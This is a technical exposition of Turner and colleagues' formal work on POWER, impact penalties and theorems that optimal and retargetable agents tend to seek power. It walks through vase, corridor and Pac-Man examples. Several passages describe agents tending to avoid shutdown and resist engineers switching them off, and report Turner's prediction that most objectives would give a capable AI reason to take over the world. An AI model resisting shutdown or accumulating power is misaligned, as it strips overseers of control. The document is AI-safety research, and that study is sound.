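The gridworld result led directly to the work on power. Turner said on AXRP that in 2019 the formal reason random goals worked was a mystery, and that the power paper was an attempt to find out which features of the world were responsible. Turner began by asking what AUP would do in very small decision processes, and realised that the answer would also be relevant to instrumental convergence. If some states are useful for most goals, then agents with most goals have a reason to reach those states.

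The order of Turner's forum posts fits this account. In the series *Reframing Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019), Turner put a post on power-seeking in the middle of a discussion of what impact is and how to limit it. In the 2021 power paper, Turner and colleagues cite the AUP paper for the speculation that a state's optimal value correlates strongly across reward functions. They also cite a 2015 paper by Tom Schaul and colleagues, who trained networks to predict values for many goals at once. The networks learned regularities across those goals, which suggests that some states are valuable for many of them.

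### From average value to POWER

If some states serve many goals, averaging over goals is a natural way to find them. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be a probability distribution over reward functions. The *average optimal value* of a state is

$$V^*_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)\right].$$

Turner and colleagues connect this quantity with a philosophical view of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money is a form of power in this sense because it helps with many goals, while a physically restrained person has little power because restraint makes most goals harder.

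Average optimal value has two faults as a measure of this ability. It includes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which the agent can no longer do anything about. It also tends to grow without limit as the discount rate approaches 1, since the agent then adds up ever more future rewards at nearly full weight. POWER corrects both:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

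Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the starting state. The later rewards have weights $\gamma, \gamma^2, \gamma^3, \ldots$, which add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so the factor in front turns the sum into a weighted average. This puts POWER on the same scale as the reward for a single step. POWER also has a well-defined value at a discount rate of 1, where the agent cares about its long-run average reward.

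The simplest example gives each state an independent random reward, uniform between 0 and 1. In a dead end, the agent collects the same reward $r$ at every step, for a discounted total of $r/(1-\gamma)$. Subtracting the first $r$ leaves $\gamma r/(1-\gamma)$, and multiplying by $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ gives $r$, which is 1/2 on average. If the agent can either stay where it is or move one step to another state where it can stay, then from the next step on it can collect the larger of two random rewards, which is 2/3 on average. The largest of $n$ such rewards averages $n/(n+1)$.

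The paper also works out an intermediate case, in which the agent can stay where it is or visit a second state that it must leave at once. If the second state has the higher reward, the agent can collect that reward only every other step. POWER is then

$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma}\left(\frac{2}{3}+\frac{\gamma}{2}\right),$$

which falls from 2/3 for an agent that cares only about the next step to 7/12 for one that is very patient. The second state is worth less than a second place to stay, but more than nothing.

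In the vase example, the robot in Start can reach any of the three states in one step and stay there, so its POWER is 3/4. The same is true in Across. In Broken it is 1/2. Breaking the vase therefore lowers the robot's POWER by 1/4, while going around leaves it unchanged. More generally, Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in either direction in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most $1-\gamma$.

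These values depend on the distribution. If $\mathcal{D}$ contains only the goal of being in the dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER. A claim that one state is more powerful than another therefore requires either a particular distribution or an argument that covers many distributions. The theorems in the power paper provide the second kind of support.

The definition also assumes that the agent finds the best policy, which can give odd results. Some policy would have a lottery player pick the winning ticket, but nobody would say that the player has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of POWER, which uses the best policy the agent knows instead of the best that exists. Their example is a fork with an astronomical number of actions on each side. On the left, half the actions lead to one end state and half to another. On the right, one action leads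 to a third end state, one to a fourth, and all the others to a fifth.

For an optimal and very patient agent with uniform random goals, POWER is 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. An agent that learns by trial and error will practically never discover the two rare actions, so the right side is effectively a dead end for it, with a POWER of 1/2. The POWER available to a learning agent is closer to what AUP measures in practice. The auxiliary Q-functions in SafeLife came from a network with limited training, so the penalty depends on the network's learned estimate of what the agent can achieve.

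### Where POWER and empowerment disagree

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had considered penalising empowerment, which is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's next $n$ actions and what it observes after them. Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in $n$ steps. The robot with the vase has about 1.6 bits of empowerment in Start, where it can reach three states, and none in Broken. POWER also ranks Start above Broken.

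Empowerment and POWER can disagree because empowerment depends only on what the agent observes at step $n$, and someone has to choose $n$. Turner and colleagues give a case where empowerment depends on whether $n$ is even. For example, suppose a robot starts in a corridor and must return there after every visit to one of two rooms. Its empowerment is one bit when $n$ is odd, because it can be in either room, and zero when $n$ is even, because it can only be in the corridor. Empowerment keeps alternating however large $n$ gets, while POWER with uniform random goals converges to 7/12 as the robot looks further ahead.

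Their other case concerns control over the route. Suppose a traveller stops in one of two towns on the way to one of two final destinations. In the first rail network, each town has trains to only one destination, and in the second, each has trains to both. In either network, the traveller can reach two places after one step and two after two steps, so empowerment is one bit at every horizon. But only the second network lets the traveller choose the better town and the better destination independently. With a discount rate of 0.5, POWER is about 0.62 in the first network and 0.67 in the second.

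Turner and colleagues acknowledge that a version of empowerment that measured control over whole sequences of states might handle these cases. They prefer POWER for decision processes because it uses optimal value, which already accounts for the agent's discount rate. Unlike empowerment, though, POWER requires a distribution over goals.

### A lower limit on the penalty

The definitions of POWER and the AUP penalty both contain optimal values for random goals, and a short derivation links them. Suppose that rewards depend only on the state and that each state's reward is an independent draw from the same distribution. Let $s_a$ be the state that follows action $a$, and $s_\varnothing$ the state that follows doing nothing. Either may be random, and $\mathbb{E}$ without a subscript averages over that chance. The reward for the current state is the same in both cases, so it cancels:

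$$\left|Q_R(s,a) - Q_R(s,\varnothing)\right| = \gamma\left|\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s_a)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s_\varnothing)\right]\right|.$$

The average of some absolute values is never smaller than the absolute value of their average, because gains and losses can cancel in the second but not in the first. Averaging over reward functions therefore gives

$$\mathbb{E}_R\left|Q_R(s,a) - Q_R(s,\varnothing)\right| \ge \gamma\left|\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_{\mathcal{D}}(s_a)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[V^*_{\mathcal{D}}(s_\varnothing)\right]\right|.$$

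Rearranging the definition of POWER shows that average optimal value equals $\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)$ plus the average reward of the state itself. That average reward is the same in every state, so it cancels too:

$$\mathbb{E}_R\left|Q_R(s,a) - Q_R(s,\varnothing)\right| \ge \frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma}\left|\mathbb{E}\left[\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s_a,\gamma)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s_\varnothing,\gamma)\right]\right|.$$

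The left side is the expected penalty per auxiliary function, before scaling and before multiplying by $\lambda$. An action's average penalty is at least proportional to the change it makes in the agent's POWER, whether up or down.

Turner's thesis contains most of this argument. It treats the AUP penalty as a sampled estimate of an "attainable utility distance" between the results of acting and of doing nothing, and proves that this distance is at least the difference in average optimal value. Turner presents this as a result about POWER, but the formula uses average optimal value, and the last step above works only if the average reward is the same in every state. Otherwise, the correction is at most one step's reward, which matters little to a patient agent.

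In the vase example, with a discount rate of 0.9, the factor $\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$ is 8.1. Breaking the vase lowers POWER by 1/4, so its expected penalty is at least 2.03, and the exact value is 2.26. For the detour, the lower bound is zero and the exact value is 0.30. At the discount rate of 0.996 used in Turner's gridworlds, the factor rises to 248, so even small changes in POWER lead to large unscaled penalties.

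The inequality also helps explain why the agent without a model failed the off-switch test. Its POWER is almost the same after waiting one step as after disabling the switch, so the lower bound on the penalty is close to zero. With inaction rollouts, the difference in POWER is large.

### Moves that leave POWER unchanged

The converse of the inequality fails, because the penalty can be large when POWER doesn't change. Suppose a very patient agent is on a conveyor belt that will carry it into the left of two rooms unless it steps off into the right one. Neither room has an exit, and each has several places where the agent can stay. Rewards are uniform random numbers as before.

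If each room has two places, the agent's POWER is 2/3 in both, because the larger of two random numbers averages 2/3. But a particular goal will usually favour one room. The largest of all four numbers averages 4/5, so the average gap between the rooms' best rewards is $2 \times 4/5 - 2/3 - 2/3 = 4/15$. The same method gives the other cases.

| Room if the agent does nothing | Room if it steps off | Change in POWER | Average change in attainable reward per step |
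|---|---|---|---|
| one place | one other place | 0 | 0.33 |
| two places | two other places | 0 | 0.27 |
| two places | one other place | −0.17 | 0.33 |
| ten places | ten other places | 0 | 0.09 |
| ten places | one other place | −0.41 | 0.42 |

When the agent has few options, the penalty for a sideways move is nearly as large as the penalty for losing POWER. Swapping two places for two others gets four-fifths of the penalty for swapping them for a dead end. With ten places in each room, the sideways move gets only about a fifth of the dead end's penalty, because ten places will almost always include a good one for any given goal. So the penalty tracks POWER more closely when the agent has many options. A sideways move still gets some penalty, since Turner proves that the attainable utility distance is zero only when acting and doing nothing lead to the same states with the same probabilities.

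This extra sensitivity helps avoid side effects. A penalty on changes in POWER alone would let a robot wreck everything in one room as long as it gained access to another room with equally good options. The goal its designers should have given it might depend on something in the first room. AUP penalises this behaviour because it makes some of the random goals harder to achieve.

It also means that a large penalty isn't evidence that an agent has sought or lost power. In the thesis, Turner conjectures that AUP protects the green cells in SafeLife because destroying them lowers POWER. The experiments didn't measure POWER, and the penalty would have discouraged many changes to the board that left POWER the same.

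### What uniform random goals leave out

Suppose a room has ten vases, and a robot can break any of them but can't mend them. There are 1,024 possible arrangements of whole and broken vases. If each arrangement has its own independent random reward, a very patient robot has a POWER of 1,024/1,025 while all the vases are whole. After it breaks one, it can still reach 512 arrangements, so its POWER is 512/513. Breaking the first vase lowers POWER by about 0.001, while breaking the tenth lowers it from 2/3 to 1/2.

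Breaking the first vase lowers POWER very little because the best of 512 random rewards is nearly always close to 1, so the robot can do almost as well without the vase. Relative reachability has the opposite bias, since most of its penalty comes from the first few breakages. Empowerment falls by exactly one bit with each broken vase, provided the horizon is at least ten steps, which makes it a more sensible measure than POWER in this room.

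The problem is that these goals give each arrangement an independent reward, so the reward for nine whole vases tends to be no closer to the reward for ten than to the reward for none. Suppose instead that each vase has one random reward for being whole and another for being broken, and that the total reward is the average over the ten vases. Then POWER falls from 2/3 to 1/2 in ten equal steps, one for each vase broken. Every arrangement still has the same average reward across goals, so the lower limit on the penalty still applies.

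Goals about objects, which Turner recommended on AXRP, still don't capture what people want if their rewards are drawn from a uniform distribution. A broken vase is then as likely to be desirable as a whole one, and POWER falls by the same amount whether the robot breaks a family heirloom or a jam jar. POWER, as an average over goals, measures how much a change limits what the robot could do, but not how much people would mind.

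One could instead draw the goals from a distribution that reflects what people probably want, and another chapter of Turner's thesis describes a game in which doing so is right. A person knows the true reward function and will tell the agent at a later time that the agent can't influence. Until then, the agent has only a probability distribution over possible reward functions. Turner proves that the agent's best policy balances the reward it expects before then against its average optimal value under that distribution, which is its ability to pursue the plausible goals once it learns the true one. This objective discourages losses of ability, but unlike AUP, it also rewards gains.

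Turner gives the example of an Uber driver with no passenger, who heads for a spot where they can quickly reach a range of probable customers. Being able to reach more streets doesn't help if nobody on those streets is likely to want a ride.

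## The proof that optimal policies tend to seek power

Because POWER depends on the choice of goals, Turner and colleagues needed a way to compare states that holds across many distributions of goals. They also wanted to show that an agent with an arbitrary goal usually does best by going where POWER is higher, which doesn't follow from the definition of POWER. They got both from a symmetry argument. Suppose one side of a fork offers everything the other side offers and more. Then swapping the rewards of the two sides turns every goal that is better served on the smaller side into one that is better served on the larger side.

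The paper was partly a reply to sceptics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who had argued in 2019 that AI never had to evolve and so has no survival instinct. The agent in the proof has no instincts either. It follows the best policy for whatever reward function it has, and whether such policies tend to seek power depends on the layout of the environment.

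### Whole futures as options

An agent's options could mean its actions or the states it can reach. In the proof they are whole futures. Suppose the agent starts in state $s$ and follows a policy $\pi$ forever. Count its visits to each state, with a visit $t$ steps away counting as $\gamma^t$. The resulting list, with one number per state, is the policy's *visit distribution*:

$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}\right].$$

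Here $\mathbf{e}_{s_t}$ is a list with a 1 for the state the agent occupies at step $t$ and a 0 for every other state. $\mathcal{F}(s)$ is the set of all visit distributions available from $s$.

This way of describing options separates the environment from the goal. The value of a policy is the discounted number of visits to each state times that state's reward, added up over all states. If $f_x(\gamma)$ is the entry for state $x$ in the list $\mathbf{f}(\gamma)$, the optimal value is therefore

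$$V^*_R(s,\gamma) = \max_{\mathbf{f}\in\mathcal{F}(s)} \;\sum_{x} R(x)\, f_x(\gamma).$$

The environment fixes the menu $\mathcal{F}(s)$, and the reward function only determines which item on it is best.

Some visit distributions are never the only best choice. Suppose an agent can stay in either of two rooms or walk back and forth between them. If one room has a higher reward, staying there is better than alternating, and if the rewards are equal, alternating is no better than staying. Turner and colleagues call a visit distribution *non-dominated* if some reward function and discount rate make it strictly better than every alternative, and they write $\mathcal{F}_{\text{nd}}(s)$ for the set of these. The other visit distributions are dominated, and removing them never changes the optimal value.

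The last ingredient is the *optimality probability* of an action, which is the chance that the action is optimal for a reward function drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a,\gamma) = \mathbb{P}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left(\text{some optimal policy for } R \text{ takes action } a \text{ in } s\right).$$

With a discount rate of 0, only the next state's reward affects the agent's choice. If the rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each neighbouring state is equally likely to be the best. If $\mathcal{D}$ instead contains a single reward function, the probability that a given neighbouring state is the best is 0 or 1, so this probability seems to depend entirely on which goals one expects.

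### A fork with a copy on one side

The paper's main example is a graph of eight states, which are easier to follow as rooms. From Start, the agent can go three ways, and it can't return. One way leads to Off, a terminal state. Another leads to a left hall with doors to left rooms 1 and 2, and the third leads to a right hall with doors to right rooms 1 and 2.

On each side the agent can walk between the two rooms. It can stay in left room 1 indefinitely, but it has to leave left room 2 after one step. On the right it can stay in either room.

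| What the agent does after the hall | Possible on the left | Possible on the right |
|---|---|---|
| goes to room 1 and stays | yes | yes |
| goes to room 1, then alternates | yes | yes |
| goes to room 2, then to room 1 and stays | yes | yes |
| goes to room 2, then alternates | yes | yes |
| goes to room 2 and stays | no | yes |
| goes to room 1, then to room 2 and stays | no | yes |

Every future on the left has an exact copy on the right, and the right has two more. Only one of these two can ever be the unique best choice. The other, stopping in room 1 before settling in room 2, is never strictly better than settling immediately in the better room.

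The proof works because the right side contains a copy of the left. Counting options would not be enough, because each side has two once dominated futures are excluded. On the left, the agent can settle in room 1 or alternate between rooms, starting in room 2. On the right, it can settle in either room.

### Swapping the rewards

Let $\phi$ be the permutation that swaps the two halls, the two rooms numbered 1 and the two rooms numbered 2, and leaves Start and Off alone. Applying $\phi$ to a reward function $R$ produces a new reward function $\phi \cdot R$, in which each room has the reward that $R$ gives its counterpart on the other side. The following goals show the effect on an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, so the halls don't matter.

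| | Left room 1 | Left room 2 | Right room 1 | Right room 2 | Best average on the left | Best average on the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal A | 5 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Goal A, swapped | 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Goal B | 4 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 6 |
| Goal B, swapped | 5 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |

With goal A the agent should go left and alternate between the rooms, for an average of 6. After the swap it should go right, where it can do better than 6 by staying in the room worth 7. With goal B it should go right both times. No goal makes left the better side both before and after the swap.

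The proof of this takes one line. Write $V_{\text{left}}(R)$ and $V_{\text{right}}(R)$ for the value of the best future on each side. After the swap, the copies on the right have the rewards that the originals on the left had, so $V_{\text{right}}(\phi\cdot R)$ is at least $V_{\text{left}}(R)$. Swapping twice restores the original rewards, so the same reasoning starting from $\phi \cdot R$ shows that $V_{\text{right}}(R)$ is at least $V_{\text{left}}(\phi\cdot R)$. If the left was strictly better to begin with, then

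$$V_{\text{right}}(\phi\cdot R) \;\ge\; V_{\text{left}}(R) \;>\; V_{\text{right}}(R) \;\ge\; V_{\text{left}}(\phi\cdot R),$$

and the right is strictly better after the swap.

The *orbit* of a reward function is the set of all reward functions that result from shuffling its rewards among the states, so it contains the swapped version of each of its members. If the eight states have eight different rewards, the orbit has 40,320 members, and $\phi$ sorts them into 20,160 pairs. Left can be the better side for at most one member of each pair, so at least half of the orbit doesn't favour left, whatever the rewards and discount rate are.

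The same reasoning works for a distribution of goals. Shuffling the states in every reward function that $\mathcal{D}$ might produce gives a new distribution $\phi\cdot\mathcal{D}$, and the orbit of $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of all such distributions. A single known goal is the special case in which $\mathcal{D}$ always produces the same reward function.

### What "for most" means

Turner and colleagues compare the orbit to an electorate in which each member votes on which of two quantities is larger. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be quantities that depend on the distribution, such as the optimality probabilities of going right and going left. The statement $f_1(\mathcal{D}) \ge_{\text{most}} f_2(\mathcal{D})$ means that for every distribution $\mathcal{D}$ in the class under discussion,

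$$\left|\{\mathcal{D}' \in \text{orbit}(\mathcal{D}) : f_1(\mathcal{D}') > f_2(\mathcal{D}')\}\right| \;\ge\; \left|\{\mathcal{D}' \in \text{orbit}(\mathcal{D}) : f_1(\mathcal{D}') < f_2(\mathcal{D}')\}\right|.$$

The inequality has to hold within each orbit separately, so a large majority in one can't make up for a minority in another. Members for which the two quantities are equal don't count on either side. So $f_1 \ge f_2$ for at least half the members of every orbit.

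The definition uses "most" loosely, since an even split satisfies it. Suppose a goal gives a reward of 1 in one of the eight states and 0 in the others, and the discount rate is between 0 and 1. The orbit has eight members, one for each state that could hold the reward. Left is better for three of them and right is better for three. The other two put the reward in Off or Start, which favors neither direction.

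For this reason, each result has a second part with a stronger condition. If the larger side also offers a non-dominated future that isn't in the copy, then the reverse statement, with the two sides exchanged, is false. This means that in some orbits, strictly more members make the larger side more likely to be optimal than make the smaller side more likely. This happens, for example, when each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Shuffling the states doesn't change that distribution, so its orbit has only one member, and the larger side is strictly more likely to be optimal. With uniform rewards and a very patient agent, going right in the eight-state example is optimal for about 47% of goals, going left for 29% and going to Off for 24%.

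Counting the members of an orbit also gives every shuffled goal equal weight. Turner and colleagues note that designers may be more likely to specify some of these goals than others, and this became one of the main objections to the theorems.

### Two results for every discount rate

Proposition 6.6 compares the POWER of two states. One set of futures *contains a copy* of another if some permutation of the states turns the second set into part of the first, and applying the permutation twice changes nothing. Suppose that $\mathcal{F}(s)$ contains a copy of $\mathcal{F}_{\text{nd}}(s')$. Then for every discount rate from 0 to 1 and every distribution with bounded rewards,

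$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) \;\ge_{\text{most}}\; \text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s',\gamma).$$

If $s$ also has a non-dominated future outside the copy of $\mathcal{F}_{\text{nd}}(s')$, the reverse statement fails for every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1.

In the example, the agent has three futures from right room 1, two from left room 1 and one from Off. The proposition shows that right room 1 has at least as much POWER as left room 1 for most distributions, and that left room 1 has at least as much as Off for most distributions. Turner and colleagues warn that it doesn't follow that most distributions rank all three states in that order, because the two majorities may consist of different distributions.

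Proposition 6.9 is about actions and connects POWER with optimal behaviour. Let $F_a$ be the set of futures from $s$ under policies that take action $a$ there, and let $s_a$ be the state that follows $a$. Suppose that $F_a$ contains a copy of $F_{a'}$. The proposition has two parts, each with its own extra condition.

If the agent can never return to $s$ after taking $a'$, then for every discount rate and every distribution with bounded rewards,

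$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s_a,\gamma)\right] \;\ge_{\text{most}}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s_{a'},\gamma)\right].$$

The condition is there because $F_{a'}$ covers only policies that take $a'$ every time they are in $s$. An agent that could return to $s$ and choose a different action would have more options than $F_{a'}$ includes.

If the agent can reach the states that lie beyond $a$ and $a'$ only by taking one of these two actions in $s$, or an action with identical effects, then for every discount rate and any distribution at all,

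$$\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a,\gamma) \;\ge_{\text{most}}\; \mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a',\gamma).$$

This condition is needed because an optimal action has to beat every alternative. In the eight-state example, going right must also beat going to Off. The swap changes the rewards in the rooms but must not change the value of the remaining actions, as it would if another corridor from Start also led to the rooms. As in Proposition 6.6, both reverse statements fail for discount rates strictly between 0 and 1 if $a$ also leads to a future outside the copy that is non-dominated from $s$.

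Proposition 6.9 also applies to side effects. Turner and colleagues write that it "suggests" that optimal policies tend not to break a vase immediately, because doing so would strictly reduce the agent's options. In the three-state example from the beginning of this report, the short way across the room leads to Broken, where the robot stays forever. The long way leads to Across, where it can stay, go back or break the vase. Swapping Across and Broken shows that the long way leads to at least as much POWER as the short way for most distributions.

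The second part of the proposition doesn't cover this example, because the robot can also wait in Start. Waiting leaves both routes open, so the states beyond them are reachable in a third way. The conclusion still holds here. With independent random rewards, breaking the vase at once is best only if Broken has the highest reward of the three states, which is true for one goal in three.

Yet the robot at the beginning of this report broke the vase. It earned 1 on the far side of the room whether or not the vase was whole, and 0 in Start. Two 1s and one 0 can be assigned to the three states in three ways. If Start has the 0, both routes are optimal. If Across has it, only the short way is optimal, and if Broken has it, only the long way is. Each route is therefore optimal for two of the three goals, so neither is optimal for more goals than the other. The robot chose the short way because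 the detour carried a small penalty. This kind of damage comes from a goal that gives the same reward whether or not the vase breaks, and a tendency to keep options open doesn't prevent it when the goal makes those options equally good.

### Two results for a perfectly patient agent

Exact copies are rare. If the right-hand hall were one step longer than the left-hand one, no future on the right would match a future on the left step for step, and Proposition 6.9 wouldn't apply. Turner and colleagues therefore prove a second pair of results for an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward (a discount rate of 1), so the length of the journey makes no difference.

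Such an agent chooses among *recurrent state distributions* (RSDs), which give the share of time a policy spends in each state in the long run:

$$\mathbf{d}^{\pi,s} = \lim_{\gamma\to 1}\,(1-\gamma)\,\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma).$$

From Start, the agent has six possibilities. It can end up in Off, left room 1, right room 1 or right room 2, or it can alternate forever between the two left rooms or between the two right rooms.

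Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of RSDs available from the same state, $C$ and $C'$. It has two conditions. First, $C$ must contain a copy of $C'$. Second, the states that the agent visits under the RSDs in $C$ and $C'$ must not appear in any other non-dominated RSD, so that the swap leaves all other choices unchanged. Then for any distribution over reward functions,

$$\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(C, \text{average}) \;\ge_{\text{most}}\; \mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(C', \text{average}),$$

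where $\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(C,\text{average})$ is the probability that some policy with the highest average reward ends up in $C$. If $C$ also includes a non-dominated RSD outside the copy, the reverse statement fails.

These conditions are much easier to meet, because environments tend to contain repeated structures. Suppose a robot has to choose between a door that leads to one room and a door that leads to two more rooms just like it, and it can't come back. Swapping the single room with one of the pair satisfies the theorem's conditions, however long the corridors to the rooms are. The robot therefore tends to choose the door to the two rooms. Proposition 6.12 makes the same comparison for POWER at a discount rate of 1. When the two sides of a fork have no long-run states in common, as here, the choice that tends to be optimal also tends to lead to more POWER.

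Corollary 6.14 is the simplest of the results and the one behind the claims about shutdown. Suppose the agent can get to state $x$ and stay there, and can also get to at least one other state and stay there. Then for any distribution,

$$\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}\left(\text{RSD}(s)\setminus\{\mathbf{e}_x\},\ \text{average}\right) \;\ge_{\text{most}}\; \mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}\left(\{\mathbf{e}_x\},\ \text{average}\right),$$

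where $\mathbf{e}_x$ stands for spending all one's time in $x$. The proof swaps $x$ with the other state. The second condition of Theorem 6.13 holds automatically, because the two sets being compared already include every RSD. If there is a third place to stay, the reverse statement fails.

Propositions 6.6 and 6.9 hold for every discount rate, while Theorem 6.13 and Corollary 6.14 hold only for average reward. Turner and colleagues can partly extend the POWER result, because POWER varies continuously with the discount rate. An action that leads to strictly more POWER at a rate of 1 therefore also does so at rates close enough to 1. They leave the corresponding step for optimal behaviour to future work. Theorem 6.13 and Corollary 6.14, the two results that are easiest to apply, therefore do not strictly cover an agent with a discount rate of 0.996, like the ones in Turner's gridworlds.

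### Shutdown and Pac-Man

If shutdown is a terminal state and the agent can reach at least two other states where it can stay, Corollary 6.14 implies that an agent that maximises average reward tends to end up in a state other than shutdown.

The tendency to seek power can be strong. Suppose there are nine other states in which the agent could stay, and all ten rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each of the ten states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best for one reward function in ten. With 99 other states, it is best for one in a hundred. The corollary guarantees only that shutdown is best for at most half of reward functions, because its proof uses a single swap. Turner later proved stronger bounds.

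The corollary concerns where an agent ends up, and an agent may pass through a state without ending up in it. For example, the result implies that a robot tends not to stay at the exact centre of a room forever, but it may well idle there for a while or cross that spot on its way to another. An agent can't leave Off, so one that isn't going to end up there must never enter it.

Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, keeping the rules of the game and discarding its score. In their example, the player will run into a ghost by going left. Each death leads to a "game over" state that shows the final configuration of the board, and the player stays there permanently. Going left lets the player reach only one such state, while the other directions leave thousands of possible endings open. A player who maximises average reward therefore doesn't go left for most reward functions over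 the states of the game. Most of those reward functions look nothing like the ordinary score, so eating more dots isn't the reason the player avoids the ghost.

The example also shows how much depends on the way a designer represents shutdown. A Pac-Man game can end in many different "game over" states, and some of the thousands of other endings are simply later deaths, so the player may avoid this death only to reach another. The corollary therefore supports the claim that the player tends to avoid dying immediately, but not that it tends to survive. That may still be a problem for engineers who want to switch off a machine now, because a machine that prefers a different ending would have a reason to stop them.

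### Why more POWER can be a detour

Optimal policies can tend to choose states with less POWER, so the link between optimality and power-seeking isn't true by definition, even though POWER is the average ability to achieve goals. Appendix B of the paper contains a counterexample. At a state $s_1$, the agent can go north or north-east. With independent uniform rewards and a discount rate of 1, the state to the north has a POWER of 3/4 and the one to the north-east has 2/3, but going north-east is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions.

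The following layout gives the same numbers. A traveller at a crossroads can go north to a viewpoint or north-east to a village. At the viewpoint, the traveller can stay forever or walk on to the village, which has two houses, and settle in either. The viewpoint therefore leaves three places to end up, and the best of three uniform rewards averages 3/4. The village leaves two, and the best of two averages 2/3.

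Each of the three places has the highest reward for one-third of goals. If the viewpoint is best, the traveller should go north. If one of the houses is best, the traveller could still get there by going north, but that route takes one step longer, and the traveller would spend that step at the viewpoint instead of in the best house, where the reward is higher. So for two-thirds of goals the traveller should go straight to the village.

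POWER and optimality probability give different results because POWER is an average, so it depends on how much each goal gains or loses, while optimality probability depends only on which action is better for each goal. Going north allows a higher long-run average reward for the goals that favour the viewpoint and the same for all the others, since a one-step delay does not affect that average when the agent is perfectly patient. For optimality probability, the size of the difference does not matter, so arriving one step late counts as much as a large loss. Turner and colleagues compare this to the difference between a mean and a median.

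The appendix shows that the disagreement extends beyond uniform rewards. Both of the village's long-run choices are also available from the viewpoint, so going north leads to at least as much POWER for most distributions, but it doesn't tend to be optimal. "Tends to lead to more POWER" and "tends to be optimal" therefore need separate proofs.

The four results avoid this case through their conditions. Proposition 6.9 requires the futures after one action to include a step-by-step copy of the futures after the other. Going north-east, the traveller can be in the village at the first step and in a house from the second step onwards. Going north, the traveller can't spend one step in one place and then settle in a different one. Theorem 6.13 does apply at the crossroads, and it correctly predicts that a patient traveller usually ends up in one of the houses, but it doesn't imply anything about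 which road the traveller takes. Turner and colleagues therefore advise care in inferring agents' next action from where they end up. The inference is safe at a true fork, where the two roads lead to entirely separate places.

### What the paper leaves unproved

The theorems are about keeping options open, whereas the usual worry about advanced AI is that it will take things. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal policies for very patient agents also tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of any other agents in the environment. A Markov decision process doesn't label anything as a resource or as anyone's property. Other agents appear only as part of the rules that determine the next state, so the theorems don't measure harm to them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had already proved a theorem about seizing resources, but without a way to count goals, which Turner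 and colleagues provide.

Many real tasks are also only partially observable, and trained policies are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* addresses the second problem.

Turner and colleagues conclude that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent AI agents would seek power. Turner went further in the May 2022 thesis, predicting that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI a reason to take over the world. That prediction relies on the conjecture about resources and on the assumption that the AI's environment would have the symmetries the theorems require.

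## From optimal policies to trained agents

Reinforcement learning rarely finds the best possible policy, so a theorem about optimal policies doesn't directly describe trained agents. In the 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues left extending the results to learned policies for future work. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, makes part of that extension by examining which properties of the agent the earlier proof required.

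The proof swapped the rewards of some outcomes and relied only on the agent's choice changing with them. An agent can meet that condition without maximising anything, even if it deliberately chooses badly.

### Three endings for Pac-Man

In the Pac-Man example, a ghost is about to catch the player. Suppose the game can end only with the player dying now, ending up with an apple or ending up with a cherry. A utility function gives these endings the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order. If death has the value 10, a player who maximises utility walks into the ghost. The table starts from the two utility functions that give death 10, and lists the utilities in the order death, apple, cherry.

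| Death is best | Swap death and apple | Swap death and cherry |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 5, 10, 0: apple is best | 0, 5, 10: cherry is best |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0, 10, 5: apple is best | 5, 0, 10: cherry is best |

Death is best for two of the six orders. Each utility function with one of those orders has two permutations for which death isn't best, and the four resulting orders are all different.

Turner and Tadepalli turn this observation into a general condition. A decision procedure takes a parameter $\theta$, such as a utility function or the reward function that a designer feeds into training. Let $f(A \mid \theta)$ be the probability that the outcome falls in the set $A$. The procedure is *$n$-fold retargetable* from $A$ to $B$ if, for every orbit, there are $n$ permutations $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n$ that satisfy these conditions:

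1. If $\theta$ makes $A$ more likely than $B$, then each $\phi_i \cdot \theta$ makes $B$ more likely than $A$.
2. Each $\phi_i \cdot \theta$ is itself a parameter that the procedure could receive.
3. Two different permutations never turn parameters that favour $A$ into the same parameter.

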